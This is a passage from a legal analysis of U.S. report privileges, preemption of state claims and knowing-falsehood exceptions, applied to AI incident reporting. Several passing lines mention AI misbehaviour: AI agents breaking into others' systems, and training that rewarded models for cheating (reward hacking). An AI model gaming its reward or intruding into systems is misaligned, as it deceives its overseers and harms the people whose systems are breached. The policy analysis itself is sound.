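The Washington Supreme Court disagreed with the appeals court. It read the 1995 amendment as broadly as the county did, and for that reason held it unconstitutional. It saw no valid federal interest in hiding routine local accident reports merely because somebody had also collected them for a federal programme.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). The county argued that once its public works department had obtained a copy of a police report for a funding application, the report became privileged everywhere, including in the sheriff's own files. Guillen argued that the privilege covered only documents the department had created itself. The Court rejected both positions and adopted the federal government's, under which whether a document is privileged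 depends on who holds it and why. A plaintiff can obtain an accident report from the sheriff, who made it for law enforcement, but cannot obtain the public works department's copy if the department collected it for the federal programme.

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that courts should interpret privileges narrowly because they impede the search for the truth. Guillen's reading was the narrowest available, but it would have made the 1995 amendment pointless. Thomas found no sign that Congress wanted to make plaintiffs "worse off than they would have been" if the federal funding had never existed. An injured driver can therefore still ask the sheriff for the report, as they could have before the programme. The Patient Safety Act protects less in this situation, because a copy of an ordinary record stays unprotected even when the patient safety organization holds it.

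The Court upheld the privilege under Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states, which includes making the roads used for that commerce safer. Because valid federal law overrides state law, state judges had to apply the privilege even to a state negligence claim. The Court found it enough that Congress "could reasonably believe" that protection would lead to more diligent data collection and franker discussion of hazards, and did not ask for proof that the privilege worked.

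Guillen also argued that the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, prevents Congress from setting rules of evidence for state claims in state courts. The justices declined to decide this because the lower court had not addressed it. Congress renumbered the privilege in 2021, and it now appears in the U.S. Code as *Discovery and admission as evidence of certain reports and surveys* (2023).

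### Cyber incident reports and the "sole purpose" test

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. Work-product protection would probably not cover these reports, given the Rutter's ruling, but Congress wrote separate protections into CIRCIA.

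CIRCIA's protections for incident reports are in section 681e of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*. The report is exempt from federal and state public-records laws, and submitting it does not waive any other privilege. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report. Courts and regulators cannot admit the report as evidence or order its disclosure in discovery. The same protection covers drafts, messages and other documents, but only if they were created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. CIRCIA expressly leaves discovery of everything else unchanged.

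"Sole purpose" is a stricter test than the tests judges applied to the Capital One, Clark Hill and Rutter's reports. Suppose the security team at an electricity company keeps a timeline while it fights an intrusion, and a lawyer later uses the timeline to fill in CISA's form. A plaintiff cannot obtain the form or the lawyer's drafts, but can ask for the timeline, because the team wrote it to manage the incident. Most of what a company knows in the first 72 hours will come from documents like this.

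The privilege is difficult to abuse because a company cannot protect an existing document by attaching it to a report. Plaintiffs also lose little evidence, since CISA's form will usually repeat what the company has recorded elsewhere. But the privilege probably does little to make engineers more candid in their own notes and messages, because they know a court may order the release of those. A bill on AI incident reports now before Congress borrows CIRCIA's wording and would have the same features.

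CIRCIA also bars federal, state and local governments from using information obtained solely through a CISA report to take enforcement action against the company that filed it. This limit does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its reporting requirements by filing with CISA. The federal government can still use the information to investigate or prosecute crimes arising from the incident. That exception is reassuring for victims of hacking, whom Congress mainly had in mind, but a developer whose own AI agents had broken into somebody else's systems would have more reason to worry about it.

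Companies do not yet have to file these reports. CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), the agency missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and set a target of May 2026, which it later moved to September. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. The delay also postpones the bar on lawsuits over filing, which applies only to required reports that comply with the final rule.

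### Keeping an investigator's conclusions from the jury

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents, but it does not regulate the companies involved. Under 49 U.S.C. § 1154, a court cannot admit any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence, or allow its use, in a lawsuit for damages over matters the report mentions.

Read literally, this would exclude even the Board's description of the wreckage, but the Board's regulations apply the bar only to the report in which it determines the probable cause. Courts may still admit the factual reports that its investigators write. An investigator can also testify, normally in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial), about what he or she found, but cannot offer an opinion on the cause of the accident.

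Unlike a hospital's work product, the Board's report is public. A plaintiff's lawyer can read that investigators blamed a cracked fan blade, request the engine maker's inspection records, and hire a metallurgist to examine the part. The plaintiff has to pay for this expert, who can independently reach the same conclusion but cannot strengthen it by telling the jury that the Board agrees. This restriction lets the Board announce what it believes caused a crash without in effect deciding who pays damages.

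The NTSB model depends on an independent investigator who can collect evidence without relying on the airline's own account. METR and Redwood Research came closest to that role after the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI decided what they could examine. Section 1154 also does not protect an airline's internal report on the same crash. If an AI law protected only a public investigator's findings, developers would have as much reason as before to be careful about what they wrote themselves.

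### When only the report explains what happened

All four laws protect a report but leave its underlying facts open to proof. How much this helps a plaintiff depends on whether anyone recorded the facts elsewhere. Hospitals keep medical charts, police officers write accident reports, and airliners carry flight recorders. CIRCIA comes with a duty to preserve records, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), so the evidence behind a protected report should survive. Frontier developers have more freedom to choose which test logs to keep, at least until they have reason to expect a lawsuit and must preserve relevant evidence.

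Even good records may not replace a privileged account. Suppose a surgical nurse writes, on the day of an operation and solely for the hospital's patient safety organization, that the surgeon ignored a warning. The medical chart does not mention the warning, and the patient was under anaesthetic. When the patient's lawyer questions the nurse two years later, she remembers only that people were talking. The law still lets the patient use the nurse's testimony and the chart, but the patient can no longer prove that the surgeon ignored a warning.

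Patterns are also difficult to prove without the reports. Charles wanted reports on three years of incidents at the hospital, most of them presumably involving people he did not know. The information about each incident may have been in that patient's chart, but without the occurrence reports Charles could not have known which charts to request, and medical privacy rules would have made them hard to obtain. In *Guillen*, the Supreme Court recognised that a county's hazard data similarly helped plaintiffs by putting much of their evidence in one place, and it treated this as a reason for Congress to protect the data. A privilege for near-miss reports would therefore make it much harder to show that a company had ignored repeated warnings.

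AI incidents add another difficulty because the cause may appear only in the analysis. Suppose OpenAI had submitted its August findings only to a body like a patient safety organization, under a similar privilege. LASST could still have used logs and witnesses to prove the June 27 alert, but proving that training had rewarded models for cheating would have been much harder, since no single log is likely to show that. An outside expert would need the training records and perhaps access to the models, and OpenAI would probably resist providing either. OpenAI's researchers could testify about what they had observed, but a conclusion they reached only during the protected review would probably be privileged.

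A supporter of the privilege could reply that, without it, OpenAI might never have written the analysis down, in which case LASST would have lost nothing. Justice Thomas used the same baseline in *Guillen*, and it is fair if the privilege causes companies to write reports that would not otherwise exist. In *Dowling*, the Ninth Circuit doubted that a privilege has this effect on routine safety reviews. If a company would have investigated anyway, the privilege lets it move its only good explanation out of the plaintiff's reach. The Patient Safety Act allows a hospital to run a second, unprotected analysis of the same event, but does not require one.

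Congress could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep a factual record outside the protected system, with the time of each alert, who saw it and what they decided. State record-keeping rules partly served this purpose in Kentucky and Florida. Clear drafting would avoid much of the kind of litigation that arose in those states, because developers would know from the start which document a court could order them to produce. But a record of alerts and decisions would not show why the model behaved as it did.

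A statute would need an exception for that, and section 1154's rules on cockpit voice recordings are a possible model. A plaintiff generally cannot obtain a recording through discovery. But a judge can listen to it in private and order its release, under restrictions, if the published transcript and other available evidence are not enough for a fair trial. The same test would suit a privileged AI incident report that contained the only explanation of an accident. However, nobody could then promise engineers that a frank account would stay out of court, and those with the most damaging information would have the most reason to expect its release.

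## When does federal law block state claims over shared safety information?

Most statutory privileges keep a report away from a jury, but they do not stop someone from suing a company because it reported. Claims such as defamation, invasion of privacy and negligence come from state law, so Congress must displace that law to block them. It has done so expressly for airlines that share pilots' employment records and for companies that share information about cyber threats. Both statutes leave the victims of a crash or a data breach free to sue over the harm. Federal law sometimes blocks those lawsuits too, usually because a federal agency has approved a product in detail rather than because its maker reported a problem.

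### Express and conflict preemption

Preemption is express when a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces. Small differences in the statute's wording can then decide whether a state claim survives. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a boat safety statute barring states from enforcing their own "law or regulation" on boat equipment did not displace court-made law, so a man whose wife had died after a propeller struck her could still sue the engine's maker. If Congress instead displaces every state "requirement", the Court usually reads the word to include negligence duties.

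Even without an express preemption provision, a court may find that state law conflicts with federal law. The clearest conflict arises when nobody could obey both. If a federal law required an employer to disclose a safety record and a state law prohibited it, the federal law would override the state law. A court can also displace a state law that obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, even if a company could comply with both laws.

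A voluntary reporting programme almost never makes it impossible to obey both federal and state law, because a company can comply with both by staying silent. The company would have to argue instead that state law is an obstacle to the federal programme. That argument can succeed against an outright ban. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), a federal statute allowed national banks to sell insurance in small towns, Florida prohibited it, and the Supreme Court sided with the bank. The argument is weaker against a defamation claim, which penalises only false statements, because a judge could reasonably doubt that a reporting programme depends on companies being free to make false statements. Companies that want certainty therefore need Congress to write protection from state claims into the statute.

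Many statutes also contain a saving clause specifying the laws or claims that the statute leaves untouched, but this clause does not always protect a state claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver who had crashed a 1987 Honda argued that the company should have fitted an airbag. The federal vehicle safety statute preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court blocked her claim 5–4 because the Department of Transportation had deliberately let manufacturers choose among airbags, automatic seatbelts and other devices. A state-law duty to install airbags would have removed that choice.

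### What one airline can tell another about a pilot

In December 1994, a Flagship Airlines commuter plane crashed near Raleigh-Durham airport in North Carolina, killing 15 people. The captain had performed poorly at his previous airline, and Flagship had hired him without seeing that airline's records. An airline that shared a bad evaluation risked a lawsuit from the pilot, while a competitor and its passengers got the benefit. Congress responded with the Pilot Records Improvement Act of 1996.

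The current version is section 44703 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Airman certificates* (2023). Its liability provisions are in subsection (j). Older writing cites them as subsection (i) because Congress renumbered them in 2010.

At first, a hiring airline had to request records from each company that had employed a pilot in the previous five years. In 2009, a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people, and investigators found that the captain had failed flight tests his airline did not know about when it hired him. Congress then ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to build a central database, which fully replaced the old requests on September 9, 2024.

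Except for the armed forces, every airline or other organisation that has employed someone as a pilot must send the FAA its records of the pilot's training and competence, including examiners' comments. It must also report disciplinary action and how the job ended. The FAA adds records of failed flight tests and any violations it has found. An airline must check all these records before a new pilot starts work.

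Subsection (j) protects the hiring airline, the organisations and people who supplied or entered the records, and their employees. A pilot who has applied for a job cannot sue any of them for defamation, invasion of privacy, negligence, interference with contract "or otherwise" over the sharing or use of the records. The bar covers both state and federal claims. Interference with contract is the claim a pilot would naturally bring after losing a job offer because of an unfair evaluation.

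This bar applies only if the pilot has signed a release from liability, but an airline may refuse to hire anyone who will not sign one. A separate preemption clause, which does not mention a release, forbids states and local governments to enforce any law that "prohibits, penalizes, or imposes liability for" sharing or using the records as the statute provides. The clause displaces a state privacy law that forbids employers to disclose evaluations. Because it also mentions liability, it covers court-made claims more clearly than the boating statute in *Sprietsma* did.

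A chief pilot who phones a friend at another airline to warn about a former colleague gets neither protection, because the call is not part of the statutory system. The statute also makes an exception for certain records that the supplier knew were false.

Pilots get some rights in exchange for the claims they lose. An airline needs a pilot's written consent to see the records and may use them only to decide whether to hire that pilot. The pilot can obtain a copy from the FAA and submit written corrections, though an inaccurate evaluation may still keep the pilot from being hired. A law that only barred defamation claims over AI incident reports would give a wrongly blamed supplier no such way to challenge a report.

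Suppose an airline hires a pilot despite three failed tests in the database, and the pilot later causes a crash. The passengers' families can still sue the airline for careless hiring, because the bar on lawsuits covers only claims by or on behalf of job applicants. The airline might argue that the preemption clause blocks the suit because it forbids liability for "using" the records. That argument is weak, because the families object to the hiring of a dangerous pilot, and they would have the same complaint if the airline had never checked the records.

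The families may also be able to use the records as evidence. Under subsection (k), the rules on sharing do not prevent a court from obtaining a pilot's records in a proceeding about an accident. Congress thus judged that employers would share candid evaluations without a promise to keep them out of court, although it also required them to share.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

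Companies that share information about cyberattacks face other kinds of lawsuits too. Customers may object if the information includes their personal data, and regular exchanges between competitors can look like collusion. CNA notes that monitoring a network for intruders might also break wiretapping rules. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects companies against all three. Lawyers often call it CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency CISA and the reporting law CIRCIA.

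The 2015 Act protects the sharing of two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as signs that someone is probing a network, a weakness in software, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an attack caused, including a description of the stolen data. A "defensive measure" is a tool or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. Both definitions are technical, so they cover how an intruder got in far more clearly than why a manager ignored an alert. Whether they cover incidents caused by a developer's own AI is a separate question.

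The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure in accordance with the Act. It covers defamation, privacy and all other claims because, unlike the pilot-records statute, it does not list the claims it bars.

To qualify for the shield, a company must share for a cybersecurity purpose and protect the information against unauthorised access. Before sharing, it must remove any information about specific people that it knows to be personal and not directly related to the threat, or use software that does this. If it shares electronically with the federal government, it generally has to use a system run by the Department of Homeland Security, with exceptions that include telling its own federal regulator about a threat. A company that emails an indicator straight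 to an FBI agent may be acting lawfully but could still lose the shield.

Sharing information with the federal government under the Act does not waive attorney-client privilege, trade-secret protection or any other legal protection. The information is also exempt from public-records requests. But the non-waiver rule does not cover sharing with other companies. If a developer sent its competitors a description of a software flaw along with its lawyers' analysis of who was at fault, it would risk losing the privilege for the analysis. Sending only the technical details would be safer.

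The antitrust exemption, by contrast, mainly covers sharing between companies. Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures, or help one another prevent, investigate or contain an attack, without violating federal antitrust law. They still may not fix prices, divide up customers, organise a boycott, or exchange information about prices or future business plans. A small industry probably needs this exemption most, because a few dominant companies that meet regularly will attract suspicion whatever they discuss.

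The Act's preemption clause displaces any state law that "restricts or otherwise expressly regulates" an activity the Act authorises. A state ban on disclosing network data would clearly qualify. Ordinary defamation law may not, because it applies to everyone and does not mention cybersecurity. This uncertainty rarely matters, because the liability shield requires courts to dismiss the defamation suit. The Act is less helpful to a company that has promised a supplier secrecy, because its terms do not override contracts.

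The shield does not protect a company from claims over the attack itself. Suppose a hacker steals patients' records from a hospital, and the hospital warns other hospitals the same day. The patients can sue over the hospital's poor security but not over the warning. They may be able to use the warning as evidence, because the Act does not make it inadmissible, but a report that the hospital filed under CIRCIA would be inadmissible.

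Suppose a second hospital received the warning, did nothing, and lost its own patients' records a week later. The 2015 Act creates no duty to act on an indicator, but the patients would sue under state negligence law and use the warning to show that the hospital knew of the danger. The hospital could reply that the Act bars lawsuits for "receipt" of an indicator, although the patients would be suing over what it failed to do afterwards. Accepting warnings from other companies may therefore carry some legal risk, which could deter cautious companies from joining a sharing group.

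### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the 2015 Act a ten-year term, which ended on September 30, 2025. The Act lapsed during the government shutdown that followed, and Congress revived it in November 2025. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Congress has since renewed it only for short periods in government funding bills. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the Act has lapsed twice.

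The Act is in force in early December 2026 but will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. A funding bill set that date (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*), and President Trump signed it on September 2 (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*). On December 2, lawmakers were discussing another funding bill that would last until late March (The Business Times, *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*), but they had not agreed on it, mainly because of a dispute over the war with Iran. If the bill passes and extends the Act as earlier ones did, the Act will probably face another deadline in the spring.

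The Act has support in both parties, and the main obstacle to a longer extension is Rand Paul of Kentucky, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. Paul told Roll Call that he would support a long-term extension if it included his amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal 2035. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so Paul will lose the chairmanship, but Peters is retiring and someone else will have to take up his bills.

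Congress could also extend the Act through the annual defence bill. The version the House passed would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In a November 1 letter, 35 business associations urged Congress to keep that provision. The Senate had not begun debating its own version, after a vote to start failed in July. Lawmakers negotiating the next funding bill have considered attaching the defence bill to it.

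After a lapse, the Act still protects companies from lawsuits over information they shared while it was in force, but not over information they share during the gap. A bill Peters introduced during the 2025 shutdown would have applied the protection retroactively to that period, but a lawyer deciding in October 2025 whether to approve a disclosure could not have relied on its passage.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations new to sharing. The alliance's members had set up their systems and agreements before the first lapse, so a gap in protection probably affects them less than it would affect companies that have not started sharing, such as those in a new group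 for AI developers.

### When federal approval blocks the injury claim

Neither of these sharing laws prevents an injured person from suing over the injury. Two Supreme Court cases about medical products show when federal law does block such suits.

In 1996, a doctor was using a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen a blocked artery near Charles Riegel's heart. The doctor inflated the balloon beyond the pressure limit on its label, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, alleging that the catheter's design and labelling were unsafe.

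The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed that specific catheter and approved its design and label before Medtronic could sell it. The agency spent an average of about 1,200 hours on each review of this kind, and manufacturers generally could not make changes that affected an approved device's safety without permission. A federal statute bars states from imposing any safety "requirement" on a medical device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the statute blocked the Riegels' claims. A New York jury that found the catheter should have been safer would in effect be requiring a different catheter from the one the FDA had approved.

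The Court had reached a different result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which involved a pacemaker. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker only because it was similar to a device already on the market, after a type of review that took about 20 hours. The same statute did not block the patient's design claim, because the agency had not required a specific design. Federal regulation blocked a state claim only where the agency had made a real decision about the safety of that particular device.

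*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) involved a prescription drug, and Congress had not enacted a clause preempting injury claims over such drugs. A clinic treating Diana Levine for a migraine injected her with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors had to amputate her forearm. The label warned of this danger but did not tell clinicians to avoid the injection method the clinic had used. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate and awarded her $7.4 million.

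Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that it could not have changed a label the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3. FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have refused the change. The Court also rejected the argument that state lawsuits obstructed federal regulation. Congress had known about such lawsuits for decades without stopping them, and the FDA had long regarded them as a useful additional source of information about dangerous drugs.

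An agency that only received incident reports from AI developers would have decided even less about a model's safety than the FDA had decided about the pacemaker's safety in *Lohr*. A developer could not plausibly argue that the agency had approved its safeguards by receiving a report that they had failed. To block the underlying state claim, the developer would probably need either a statute that displaced such claims or a federal system that approved specific safeguards and prevented the developer from adding others.

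### Lawsuits over a failure to report

*Riegel* left room for a claim based on a state duty that matches a federal one. Federal rules require device makers to tell the FDA when one of their products may have caused a death or serious injury. Patients have therefore argued that a device maker that failed to report earlier accidents also broke a matching state duty to warn. Appeals courts disagree about whether patients can sue on this basis.

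In *Hughes v. Boston Scientific* (5th Cir. 2011), a device that treats heavy menstrual bleeding with hot fluid leaked and burned Jan Hughes. She alleged that the company had broken federal rules by not reporting similar injuries to the FDA. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, allowed this part of her case to proceed. It reasoned that Mississippi already required manufacturers to give reasonable warnings, and that a failure to report could help prove that Boston Scientific had not given them.

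The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013). Richard Stengel had a pump that delivered pain medication to his spine, and tissue that grew at the tip of its tube left him paralysed. He alleged that Medtronic had learned of this risk but had not reported it to the FDA. A divided three-judge panel ruled against him in 2012. A larger panel reversed that decision the next year, holding unanimously that federal law did not block his claim because Arizona's duty to warn ran parallel to the federal duty to report.

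The Eighth Circuit had decided the opposite in the *Sprint Fidelis* litigation in 2010. Patients sued over thin wires that connected implanted defibrillators to their hearts. When a wire broke, the defibrillator could shock the patient needlessly or fail to deliver a needed shock. The patients claimed that Medtronic had reported problems too late. The court treated this claim as an attempt to enforce the federal reporting rules, and Congress had left that enforcement to the federal government. It relied on *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), in which the Supreme Court had blocked claims for lying to the FDA. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reasoned the same way in 2017. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, and it declined to hear Medtronic's appeal in *Stengel*.

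The two sides differ mainly over where the duty comes from. If state law would have required a warning even without the FDA's rules, the patient is enforcing state law, and the federal rule only shows that state law requires nothing extra. If the duty to report exists only because of the FDA's rules, the patient is enforcing federal law. The second description fits many of these cases better, because ordinary negligence law requires a manufacturer to warn its product's users or their doctors, and contains little about warning a government agency.

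In *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), the Arizona Supreme Court held that Arizona law does not require manufacturers to warn the FDA, which has no duty to pass the information on to patients. That removed most of the state-law basis for *Stengel*, although the federal ruling still stands. A California appeals court accepted a claim for failure to warn the FDA under California law in *Coleman v. Medtronic* (2014), so such claims may still be available in California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters.

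A patient whose claim survives preemption must also prove that the missing report would have prevented his injury. A concurring opinion in *Stengel* explained that he would have to show that the information would have reached his doctors in time. This is possible for medical devices because the FDA publishes many of the reports it receives. It would be much harder for someone harmed by an AI system if the law kept incident reports confidential, because nobody outside the agency would have read the missing report.

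These lawsuits encourage companies to report incidents, while claims over sharing reports discourage them from doing so. A law meant to encourage reporting should therefore avoid accidentally blocking both. The pilot-records statute displaces state liability for "furnishing or using" records, which does not obviously include withholding them. A broader clause that displaced every state claim "relating to" incident reports might also protect companies that hid incidents.

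### Why an agency's promise does not bind private plaintiffs

Some agencies encourage reporting by promising leniency. The FAA, for example, generally does not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation if the pilot promptly reports it to NASA and meets certain other conditions. This promise covers only the FAA's use of its own powers and gives the agency no control over a lawsuit by an injured passenger, who never agreed to the promise and whose claim comes from state law.

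The passenger's claim would survive even if the FAA announced that private lawsuits undermined its reporting programme, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws and a policy statement is not normally a law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court distinguished federal laws from the "priorities or preferences of federal officers". In *Wyeth*, the FDA had said in the introduction to a 2006 regulation that its approval of a label preempted state lawsuits. The Court gave this statement no weight, partly because the agency had not let states or the public comment on it first.

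In *Fellner v. Tri-Union Seafoods* (2008), the Third Circuit held that informal FDA statements did not preempt a state failure-to-warn claim. Deborah Fellner alleged that she had developed mercury poisoning after living largely on canned tuna for about five years, and that the seller should have warned her. The FDA had published advice about mercury in fish, and its commissioner had written to California's attorney general that federal law preempted the state's attempt to require warnings on tuna. But the court found that the agency had not adopted any binding rule that prohibited or required a mercury warning, so there was no federal law for Fellner's claim to conflict with.

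An agency's decision not to regulate usually does not block state claims. The Coast Guard decided not to require propeller guards on motorboats, partly because it lacked enough evidence about accidents. In *Sprietsma*, the engine's maker argued that this decision blocked the lawsuit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the Coast Guard had not decided that boats should not have propeller guards. Similarly, a regulator that chooses not to punish a company for a reported incident has not decided that the company took reasonable care.

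An agency can sometimes preempt state law with a formal regulation, as the Department of Transportation did in *Geier*. But Congress must have given it authority over the subject, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. An agency that only has power to collect incident reports would struggle to show that it could preempt state negligence claims.

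A promise of leniency may still help a company indirectly, because a plaintiff has no official finding of fault to quote if the agency imposes no penalty. But the report remains available unless another law protects it, and a state attorney general can bring a separate case. CIRCIA avoids some of these gaps because Congress wrote its protections into the statute, which binds courts and state officials as well as the agency.

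## Should protection be lost when the reporter knew the report was false?

A law that stops unfair lawsuits over incident reports can also stop fair ones, because some reporters lie. Congress often adds a knowing-falsehood exception, which removes the protection if the reporter knew the report was false. Some statutes also remove it for reckless disregard, which means making a statement despite serious doubts about its truth. The best choice depends mainly on how many honest reporters would stay silent for fear of being accused of lying, and on whether anyone other than a private plaintiff could punish a liar.

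### What the statutes provide

The table lists federal statutes roughly in order, starting with the protection that is hardest to lose.

| Report | Statute | What the law blocks | What removes the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reports of suspicious activity | 31 U.S.C. § 5318(g)(3) | Lawsuits over the report | No stated exception |
| Employers' records on pilots | 49 U.S.C. § 44703(j) | Lawsuits over the records | The supplier knew the information was false, and keeping it violated a federal criminal law |
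| Hospital reports on medical devices | 21 U.S.C. § 360i(b)(3) | Use of the report in private civil lawsuits | The reporter knew the information was false |
| Reports on doctors to the national practitioner data bank | 42 U.S.C. § 11137(c) | Civil lawsuits over the report | The reporter knew the information was false |
| Credit reports | 15 U.S.C. § 1681h(e) | Some defamation, privacy and negligence lawsuits by consumers | The information was false, and the supplier acted with malice or meant to injure the consumer |
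| Company statements on the Year 2000 computer problem | Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, section 4 | Lawsuits over inaccurate statements | Knowledge or recklessness, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence |
| Airline reports of security threats | 49 U.S.C. § 44941 | Civil lawsuits over the report | The reporter knew the report was false, inaccurate or misleading, or recklessly disregarded the truth |
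| Reports of threats to passenger transport | 6 U.S.C. § 1104 | Civil lawsuits over the report | Knowledge, recklessness, bad faith, or no objectively reasonable suspicion |
| Information given to Medicare's quality reviewers | 42 U.S.C. § 1320c-6 | Civil and criminal liability for giving it | The information was false, and the person knew or had reason to believe so |

The Medicare provision in the Social Security Administration's *Limitation on Liability* exposes a careless reporter who "had reason to believe" that the information was false. For the practitioner data bank, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immunity* removes protection only if the reporter had "actual knowledge of the falsity". A hospital that reports the wrong doctor because of sloppy record-keeping therefore keeps its protection under the data bank rule, but might lose it under the Medicare one.

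The exception for pilot records is so narrow that few pilots could use it. An airline that knowingly files a false evaluation loses its immunity only if maintaining the record also violated a federal criminal law. Most pilots therefore have to rely on their right to submit corrections.

The exception has a different effect for medical devices. The U.S. Code keeps a hospital's report out of private lawsuits unless the reporter knew that it contained false information. In that case, a court can admit the report as evidence, and a device maker that the hospital deliberately blamed could use it to prove what the hospital had said. The exception does not itself let anyone sue the hospital.

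CIRCIA and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contain no express exception for false reports, and neither does the AI Incident Reporting Act now before Congress. But the two existing statutes protect a company only if it follows their rules, and a plaintiff could argue that a deliberately false report breaks them. For example, an invented software flaw would probably not count as information needed to describe a threat. Courts would have to decide such arguments case by case, so honest companies get less certainty than the statutes seem to offer, and people harmed by false reports have no clear right to sue.

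Most of these statutes cover reports about somebody else. A bank reports its customer, a hospital reports a device maker and an airline reports a pilot, so the exception mainly protects whoever is described. A frontier developer's incident report is mostly about the developer. If the developer lies, it is more likely to hide its own mistakes than to accuse an outsider, and it would mislead regulators and other developers.

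The Year 2000 act is the closest precedent. In 1998, Congress wanted companies to tell one another whether their products would fail in 2000 because computers stored years as two digits. Companies were mostly describing their own products and had an obvious reason to exaggerate how ready they were. Congress protected honest mistakes but let customers sue over statements that a company made recklessly or knew were false.

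### An airline's call about an angry pilot

The Supreme Court's main decision on a falsehood exception is *Air Wisconsin Airlines v. Hoeper* (2014). William Hoeper was an Air Wisconsin pilot based in Denver. When the airline stopped flying his type of aircraft from there, he had to qualify on another. He failed three tests, and the airline gave him a final chance.

On December 8, 2004, Hoeper was training for that last test in a flight simulator in Virginia. He shouted and swore at the people running the session, threw down his headset, and accused the instructor of trying to make him fail. The instructor reported this to Patrick Doyle, an Air Wisconsin manager, who booked Hoeper on a flight home. The airline's managers expected to fire him.

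Hoeper also belonged to a federal programme that lets some pilots carry a gun in the cockpit. He was not allowed to carry the gun as a passenger, but the managers did not know where it was. After they discussed this, Doyle called the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In the version of the call most favourable to Hoeper, Doyle said that Hoeper might be armed, that the airline was concerned about his mental stability, and that it had fired him that day. Officers took Hoeper off the plane, searched him and asked about the gun, which was at his home in Denver. Air Wisconsin fired him the next day.

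Hoeper sued for defamation in a Colorado state court. The airline relied on a law, now in the U.S. Code as *Immunity for reporting suspicious activities*, that Congress passed two months after the September 11, 2001, attacks. It protects airlines that voluntarily report security threats, unless they know the report is "false, inaccurate, or misleading" or recklessly disregard its truth. The judge refused to end the case before trial. The jury found that Doyle had made at least one false statement knowingly or recklessly, and awarded Hoeper about $1.24 million, which the judge reduced to about $1.2 million.

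The Colorado Supreme Court upheld the award without deciding whether the statements were true. It thought Doyle had recklessly overstated the danger. In its view, he could safely have told the TSA that Hoeper had lost his temper, was about to lose his job, and belonged to the programme for armed pilots.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision in January 2014. All nine justices agreed that an airline keeps its immunity unless its report was materially false. Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained that Congress had taken the exception from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which limits defamation suits by public officials. Courts applying that case had long required a falsehood to be material. In an airline's report, a falsehood is material if a reasonable security officer would probably have considered it important in deciding how to respond.

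Six justices then applied this rule themselves and ruled for the airline. Hoeper had not yet been fired when Doyle reported that he had, but everyone involved expected it, so the mistake would not have changed the TSA's response. The justices also saw little practical difference between reporting that a possibly armed man had just lost his temper at work and reporting concern about his mental stability.

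Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Elena Kagan, agreed with the rule but would have sent the case back to Colorado. He thought a jury could find that Hoeper had merely lost his temper and that nobody at the airline had considered him unstable. His objection is reasonable, because a security officer would probably respond differently to an angry man than to a mentally unstable one with a gun.

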